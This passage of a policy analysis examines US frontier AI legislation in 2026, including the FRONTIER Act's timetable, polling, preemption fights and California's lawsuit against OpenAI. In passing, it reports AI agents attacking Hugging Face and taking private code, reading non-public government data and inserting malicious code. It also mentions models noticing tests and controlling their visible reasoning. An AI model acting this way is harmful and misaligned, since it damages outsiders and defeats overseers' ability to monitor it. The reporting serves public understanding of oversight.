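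Sarbanes-Oxley cost companies more than expected. The SEC estimated that reviewing internal controls would cost a company about $91,000 a year, excluding the outside auditor. A survey of 217 mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including the auditor. Regulators postponed the outside audit of internal controls for small companies several times, and Congress exempted them from it in 2010.

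But Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, the closest precedent for licensing IVOs. The regulator was ready to operate nine months after the law passed and published its first inspection reports, on the four largest accounting firms, in August 2004, after 25 months. That is only slightly faster than the 30 months the FRONTIER Act could take, even though accounting already had established firms and standards. The IVO timetable isn't unusually slow for a new kind of oversight, though it looks slow compared with the pace of AI development.

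### How much AI could change by 2029

Eight models in turn set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, an average of one every six weeks. At that rate, about 21 models would set new records between March 2027 and the first IVO reports in August 2029. Releases were no slower in autumn 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic brought out at least six new models between them.

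Counting releases doesn't show how much better the models are getting. In November, Pachocki published his company's pretraining losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on its own computer code. The results are in log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A model with a score of 0.99, such as GPT-3.5, gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%. At 0.76, the probability was only about 10 percentage points higher, at 47%, but OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results when they reached that level. Pachocki expects more major new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be.

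Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The time to get from 0.76 to the range Pachocki describes is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

- At 0.156 a year, it would take between five and six months.
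- At 0.022 a year, it would take between two years and nine months and three years and eight months.

At the faster speed, OpenAI could therefore reach these unknown capabilities before the Commerce Department's first rules were due, but at the slower speed, it might not have reached them by the time the first IVO reports arrived.

The faster pace is estimated from less than a year of data from one company, and the exact figure depends on how someone draws the lines. METR now puts the new pace at about four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even at four times the earlier pace, OpenAI would reach the bottom of Pachocki's range within a year. But Techkoll also reports that two broad capability indexes show no matching speedup. METR's researchers suggest that models had already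 been getting better at using longer written reasoning, which raises scores on the indexes without reducing loss.

The jump may also have been a one-time catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI made little progress in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed research produced results all at once in March 2026, and that OpenAI could quickly add computing power it hadn't been using well. OpenAI partly agrees. It attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI doing the work. If the catch-up explanation is right, the pace should slow once the backlog is gone.

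Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could conceivably cause an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Some evidence outside the loss data supports this. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that researchers estimate about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic could come from greater use of AI in research. This cause would grow stronger as the models improved, whereas a backlog would run out. A legal timetable that works for fast progress would also work for slow progress, but one designed for slow progress might not work for fast progress, so lawmakers can set a timetable without deciding who is right.

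#### What a duty written in 2026 might miss

A compute threshold would probably become outdated fastest. If training keeps getting six times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's weakest covered model by August 2029 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

An auditor's methods could go out of date almost as quickly. Pachocki expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models get better at noticing tests. Many checks also depend on reading a model's written reasoning, and according to IT之家, Kaplan has said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote there when told to. An IVO that won its licence in early 2028 with methods from 2027 might first use them in 2029. If they were obsolete by then, the bill would require its licence to be revoked, which could leave a developer with no assessor.

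Most duties also assume that an auditor can interview the people who did the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Humans are still central to this research, and agents succeeded at only 35% of attempts to launch a training run. But if the trend continues, a company in 2029 may have nobody who can explain how its newest model came to work as it does. A duty to keep records of what each agent did would then matter more than a right to interview staff.

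Very fast automated research would count only if it made one of the bill's three routes to catastrophe more likely, even though it could make every other duty in the bill too slow.

### Writing a law that works sooner

The simplest way to save time is to put duties in the law itself, as California did. The FRONTIER Act gives existing large developers a year to publish a framework, but a company that grows into that category later gets only 90 days. The largest developers already publish frameworks, so they could meet the 90-day deadline too. Applying it to them would bring the duty forward from March 2028 to the end of May 2027. But without detailed rules, companies could more easily satisfy the duty with a weak plan. Congress could accept weak plans for a few months and require companies to improve them once the rules were ready.

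A law can also say what happens if the agency is late. In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies could no longer put the remaining untreated waste in landfills. The agency issued the last standards on the day they were due. The FRONTIER Act could say that if the department is late, developers must follow the safety chapter of the EU's code until the department has its own rules. This would work only if companies disliked the fallback more than the likely rules. Otherwise they would have a reason to encourage delay.

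The same approach could fix the IVO timetable. If the department had licensed no IVOs by March 2028, the law could require developers to hire an evaluator from a temporary list, which could include the groups already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of those groups might not meet the full standard of independence, and they could be hard to replace once they had the work.

#### Interim rules

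An agency can sometimes issue a rule that applies immediately and invite comments afterwards. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress gave tanker owners until February 1993 to submit plans for dealing with a large spill. The Coast Guard published interim rules less than two weeks before the deadline, and owners had to follow them until it finished the final version in 1996.

Agencies normally need a good reason to skip advance comments, and a court can cancel the rule if it finds the reason inadequate. Congress could remove that doubt by expressly allowing interim rules for the first version of the FRONTIER Act's requirements. Interim rules would be more likely to contain mistakes, because outside experts would not have seen the text first, and those mistakes would be expensive if companies had already built their systems around the wrong requirement. Having interim rules expire after perhaps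 18 months would keep a poor one from becoming permanent by neglect.

#### Powers held in reserve

Congress could give an agency a power now that the agency can use only after a specified event, so that no new law would be needed while AI is advancing very quickly. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act partly work this way, but they require an imminent catastrophe. A lower trigger could start milder duties. For example, a 90-day waiting period could begin automatically once two independent evaluators found that AI had doubled a company's pace of research.

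Someone still has to measure whether the trigger has been met, and METR's October study of Anthropic shows how uncertain that measurement can be. Officials can also be tempted to use a reserve power for something else, as happened with phone records. Congress would have to define both the trigger and the permitted response narrowly, which makes a new kind of danger more likely to fall outside them.

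#### Automatic review

Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, so that Congress would have to review them. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. An expiry date forces a vote, but it doesn't guarantee a careful one. Putting expiry dates on AI safety duties would also risk letting useful rules lapse because Congress was busy or divided.

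Requiring an agency to review a number regularly is a milder option, but agencies don't always do it. The Oil Pollution Act limited an offshore oil operator's liability for damages to $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, and required the government to adjust its limits for inflation at least every three years. The limit was still $75 million when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, and the government didn't raise it until 2014.

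The FRONTIER Act would require the department to review its framework rules every year and its coverage thresholds every two years. The department could only raise the thresholds, so it could not lower them as training became cheaper. Congress could instead make the compute threshold fall by a set percentage each year unless the department published reasons for keeping it unchanged. Those who wanted narrower coverage would then have to act to get it. The threshold would need a lower limit, perhaps 10²⁵ operations for companies that spend little on AI, to spare universities and small startups.

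## Why has public demand not produced a federal law?

Polls throughout 2026 found large majorities in favour of regulation, but public support has so far not overcome the president's opposition, a fight over state laws, and Senate rules that let 41 members block most bills.

### What the polls found

Each of these five polls from 2026 asked something different:

- In January, 6 in 10 of the 1,005 registered voters in a poll by Fox News (2026) said that the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly.
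- In May, 77% of 1,002 registered voters told Fox News (2026) that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. On priorities, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.
- In September, 64% of adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC said that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
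- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.
- CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

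Support is probably less firm than the 68% suggests. People heard a description of the bill, and a pause "until guardrails are set up" sounds reasonable to almost anyone. Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The two views are compatible, but an opponent who kept mentioning China could probably win over some of the pause's supporters.

Concern also seems to have changed little during the year. Between January and September, the government forced Anthropic to shut off two models, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and several companies admitted to similar incidents, but the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was about 60% in the first poll and 64% in the later one. Fox asked voters about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked all adults about its development, so the wording alone could explain the four-point gap. Fox also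 found that 63% of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, barely changed from 2023.

So far, neither party has much to gain from public demand for an AI law. In an AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults said they trusted neither party on AI. Republican politicians also face a divided base, because about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

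### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, publicly backed him. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

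Lawmakers reacted within a day, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. Khanna called for a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said "This is scary stuff" on a daytime talk show.

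The Hugging Face attack had been public for seven weeks by then and had caused less alarm. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before. Coxon's warning was also much easier to follow than a technical report about agents and message boards. But Cruz and Sacks soon shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own.

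### What voters were voting about

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reported that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

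AI was clearly on many voters' minds in 2026, probably more than in earlier elections, although no earlier exit poll is directly comparable. But it wasn't the main issue. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, said that calling the 2026 vote an AI election was "just wish-casting". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. In a Marquette poll before the election, Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

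Most of the anger was also not about catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August why they opposed data centres near them, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. A town that blocks a data centre protects its water supply and avoids the noise, but the developer can train the same model elsewhere.

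Congress has responded faster on electricity. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The sponsors had introduced it only in September. Lawmakers who want credit with voters before the next election can get it from a bill like this without addressing frontier models.

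### From the June draft to December

Obernolte and Trahan's June 4 draft, the Great American AI Act, combined safety duties with research funding, teacher training and a three-year freeze on some state laws. A safety group immediately complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

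Splitting the draft into 11 bills let each committee work on its own subject and avoided a fight among eight committees, but the safety duties, the hardest part, then had to advance separately. The bills that went to the House Science Committee cleared it in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety duties, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and got no hearing before the election.

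In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. They discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill might also let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court.

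These talks rose and fell within three weeks:

- On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week.
- A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far it should go. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, had raised concerns in public.
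- On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated that they still had no agreement on the text.

Lawmakers also had very little time. The House planned to meet for only one week between mid-September and the election, and the Senate for three. On September 16, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, but Congress was out of session by mid-October.

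When lawmakers returned in November, the AI measure with the best chance of passing was a limit on chip exports, which House leaders of both parties wanted to add to the annual defence bill. Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting, add audits of recursive self-improvement and protect stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

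By then, even Democrats who wanted a law quickly had good reason to wait rather than accept a weak bill in December. Any December deal would have to pass a Republican House and Senate, whereas Democrats would control both chambers in January.

### The president's opposition

On September 14, Trump said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. This suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Later that month he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The accord relies mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

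A president's opposition matters long before a bill reaches his desk, because few lawmakers in his party want to defy him over a bill he will probably veto. In Utah, for example, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

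Fiefia doesn't seem to have suffered for it. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a local primary, but the result is some evidence that Republicans can support AI safety rules against the White House's wishes and still win a primary.

Trump's position is also less fixed than his speeches suggest. He has said that he favours kill switches, and in October his task force told companies to disclose security incidents. He may object more to rules that slow AI down than to rules for keeping officials informed.

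### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is probably the hardest part of any deal. It is the main thing technology companies want from Congress, but safety advocates could lose the state laws that are their main achievement so far.

The advocates have won most of the fights so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission also proposed a statement saying that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Colorado replaced its law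 with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Threats can therefore weaken state laws even when the government's legal case is doubtful.

The industry's argument is mostly about cost. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on December 1 that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is plausible for ordinary AI products, which may have to meet different definitions in each state. It is much less convincing for frontier safety laws, since those of California, New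 York and Illinois are similar and mainly bind a few very large companies. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions about growth.

Fiefia, who sat on the same panel, objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave matters like fraud and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risk to the federal government. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers warned Congress that companies would use a freeze to challenge state laws in court.

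Trahan's solution is a federal floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could require reports within 24 hours, but a 15-day state deadline would be overridden. Whole laws are harder to compare because a state might set a shorter deadline but cover fewer kinds of incident. A court would then have to decide which law was more protective. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring courts to compare the laws one duty at a time.

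A federal law that sets only minimum requirements gives companies little relief, since the strictest state could still set the rule for everyone. Industry therefore has less reason to support the bill, and Republicans who wanted a single national standard may stop supporting it. But Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more states. If those states pass their own AI laws, companies may come to prefer an imperfect federal law to many stricter state ones.

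### Disagreement over duties and committees

Supporters of regulation have no single bill to unite behind. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law should include. Some Democrats want audits and incident reports, some want the government to test models, and Sanders and Casar want a pause and a ban. Cantwell published her own framework on the day Trahan released her liability draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

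One disagreement is over who should be able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce that power, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval. Democrats might normally trust a federal agency with that power, but for the next two years the agency would answer to Trump.

Committees also compete for jurisdiction over AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI to bring the work together because "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", he said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz replied that taking AI away from existing committees made no sense. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their jurisdictions. These opponents have a point, since a new committee would need months to hire staff. But leaving the work with many committees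 could repeat what happened to the June draft.

### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft

AI companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms and millions more on lobbying. The election spending seems to have achieved little. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. The Journal reported in September that industry groups mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out.

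Lobbying over the text of a bill probably matters more. OpenAI and other companies say publicly that they welcome sensible rules, but the Journal reported that they have at times privately warned lawmakers against steps they find too burdensome. Voters can't easily see this lobbying, and companies can do it without openly opposing regulation.

The best-documented case is Anthropic, the company that has asked for the most regulation. On October 16, it confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill (AFP, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The draft would have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways: it gave agencies almost no power to write rules, and it had weaker emergency powers. He also credited the draft with better access for auditors, and accepted that someone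 who distrusted the current administration might sensibly limit its emergency powers (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Others criticized Anthropic's bill much more harshly. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that passing a weak law while the public was paying attention could prevent a stronger one later.

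Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, at the request of policymakers. He said some newer ideas, such as Amodei's on pacing, weren't ready. He also said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise that part so that states could still set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut models down. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere. thezvi quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

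That last point describes Congress in October fairly, but it also means that Anthropic had made concessions to opponents before negotiations began. When Amodei published his stronger principles on November 30, Bullock no longer accepted that the draft had been a mistake. He said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions" and that it had supported only one federal bill, its own (Common Dreams, 2026). He thought the company's whole lobbying record showed that it wanted as little oversight as possible. That goes too far, because Anthropic supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, although those mostly require disclosure. Amodei has promised to make federal legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested an easy way to test this, which is to write the bill that the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

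### The case for going slowly

Opponents of quick legislation make different arguments. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI agenda, calls his opponents' demands "naked political activism". Trump argues that regulation could cost the United States its lead over China, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". Schruers argues that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

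Budowich's charge is the weakest, because a warning can be both politically useful and correct. The worry about China is a reasonable objection to a long pause but a weak one to incident reports or audits, which use a small part of a developer's budget. Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, told reporters that Congress could set guardrails for the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race.

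The events of 2026 cast doubt on Trump's claim that existing law is enough. The federal hacking law is poorly suited to rogue AI agents, and the government had to resort to export controls to halt Anthropic's models.

A better argument for patience, made partly by safety advocates, is that a hurried law with strong preemption could cancel the state laws and put little in their place. Thezvi wrote that Anthropic's draft might not make people safer than having no new law. If so, the failure of the autumn talks may have done less damage than it seemed to, provided that the next Congress passes a stronger law. But while Congress delays, most of the country's frontier AI rules are left to three states.

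### What both parties support

Several duties already have sponsors in both parties. The table compares them with the Sanders-Casar bill and with what the White House has said or done.

| Duty | Main sponsors | The White House's position |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte and Scott Franklin (Republicans) | Has demanded incident disclosure and accepted voluntary audits |
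| Ability to shut a model down | Lieu (Democrat); Moran (Republican) | Trump has said he favours kill switches |
| Liability when agents hack | Murphy (Democrat); Hawley (Republican) | Prefers lawsuits to new safety rules |
| Government review before release | Gottheimer (Democrat); Lawler (Republican) | Trump's June order ruled out mandatory approval |
| A pause and a superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent); Casar (Democrat) | Opposes a slowdown |

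The duties in the first row look like the easiest place to start. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) and 11 by mid-November. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, says large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. In November, Moran and two Democrats started a House caucus on AI safety, which more than two dozen members have joined.

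But sponsoring a bill is much easier than voting for it against a president's wishes. Legislators who agree on the name of a duty may also disagree about how much it should require, as the Senate negotiators did when they discussed a duty of care without settling what counted as reasonable.

### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Republicans will have at least 173 House seats, and three are undecided. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats, and the independents who sit with them, support the bill.

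| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators are about one in 11 of the party's senators, which seems achievable for a narrow bill. Overriding a veto would take one in four Republican senators and nearly one in five Republican representatives. The Republicans who lost in November probably came mostly from competitive districts, so those who remain may depend more on Trump's supporters and be harder to persuade. The bill would also need another Republican vote for each Democrat who voted no.

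Democrats could remove the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but this would help only if Trump signed the bill. They could also use the yearly budget process, which needs just 51 votes in the Senate. That might pay for more government testers, but Senate rules would exclude most safety duties because they don't mainly affect spending or revenue.

The current Congress could still pass a bill before it ends on January 3, but Trump could block one that reached him after about December 22 by leaving it unsigned until Congress adjourned.

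A better route may be to attach a few duties to a bill that Congress feels it must pass. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the yearly defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within ten days, its only override of his first term. But Republicans were defending military pay and weapons programmes, and they might insist on removing AI duties before the bill reached him. If four Republican senators wanted the duties kept in, though, Trump would have to reject the whole defence bill to block the duties. Congress usually finishes that bill in December, so this route could produce a law by the end of 2027.

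## What can bind developers before Congress acts?

Congress may not pass a federal law before the end of 2027, and most of the law's duties would start later. Until then, developers are bound by state laws, the EU's AI Act, some older federal powers and their own promises. The fastest of these can stop a model within hours, but others carry no penalty.

| Route | Who it binds | What it can require | How soon | On breach |
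|---|---|---|---|---|
| State safety laws | Large developers active in the state | Safety plans and incident reports; audits in Illinois | California's apply now, New York's from January 2027 | Fines |
| State lawsuits under general law | Companies within reach of the state's courts | Safer testing, if a judge orders it | Weeks for an urgent order, years for a full trial | Penalties; contempt of court for defying an order |
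| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | Documents, access, safeguards, withdrawal of a model | Now | Fines |
| Federal consumer protection law | Companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers | Changed practices and outside assessments | Often years | Fines, usually only for breaking an earlier order |
| Export controls | Companies that give foreigners access to controlled technology | A licence before foreigners use a model | Hours | Fines and prison |
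| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days of early government access | Once the framework is ready | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | No deadline | None stated |

### How far state laws reach

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state's courts can easily give them orders about how they build and test models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers.

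Other states depend more on their power over what companies sell there. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the state's pork came from elsewhere. New York and Illinois could use the same reasoning to set conditions on a model that a Californian company offers to their residents. That reasoning would help them less with a model that a company uses only internally. As first passed, New York's RAISE Act covered only models that a company developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not have covered a research model tested only in San Francisco.

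No state appears to have enforced its frontier AI law yet, and New York's duties don't begin until January. Only the attorney general can seek fines under California's SB 53, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Midas Project could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan but couldn't sue the company.

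### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the rogue agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The Hugging Face attack had not triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, and Bonta sued under two older, broader laws. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, which would break the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

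OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of those incidents were cyberattacks. The complaint also describes OpenAI models reading non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

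Bonta wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, as California courts did when they penalized Johnson & Johnson about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

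The court order would matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could make OpenAI improve its monitoring, and that the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, so Bonta could learn things that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. The public might see little of this if the parties settle before trial.

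OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It can also point out that the July attack did little harm, while a public nuisance normally affects many people. The state responds that the testing put hospitals, power grids and other services at risk. No court has ruled on whether that risk is enough for a public nuisance.

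A ruling could take many years. Local governments in California sued paint companies in 2000, arguing that lead paint in homes was a public nuisance, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge could issue a temporary order much sooner, but only after finding that the state had a strong enough case.

Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, Myrow reports. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition demanding answers from the company, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A group of attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in September asking for immediate regulation, so at least some of the officials using older laws don't think those laws are enough.

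### New rules in California

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents in which a model could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, in which agents downloaded private code. It would probably not cover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police or Mythos 5's attempt to put malicious code into a public project, because neither involved confidential information. California would do better to cover any unauthorized action against an outsider.

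Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September. He signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organizations like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law appears to make developers hire anyone. On September 18 he ordered officials to speed up both laws and to study four possible additions to state law, which Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists:

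- an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits;
- verification of the safety plans and risk reports that companies already file;
- a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that includes losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

The experts' recommendations were due on November 16, less than eight weeks after *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced them. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the auditor register by December 1, 2027. California could therefore have IVO criteria almost four months before the federal ones would be due, even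 if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act by March.

Those criteria won't bind developers unless the legislature also requires them to use an IVO. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill could apply at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Newsom leaves office in January, so the new deadlines also depend on his successor keeping the order.

### Trump's order against state laws

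Trump's December 2025 order told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It can't repeal those laws, because only Congress or a valid federal rule can override them, but it can make them costly for states to keep. The order set up the Justice Department's team and threatened broadband money. It also told agencies to consider withholding other grants, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", and several civil society groups expected the order to fail in court.

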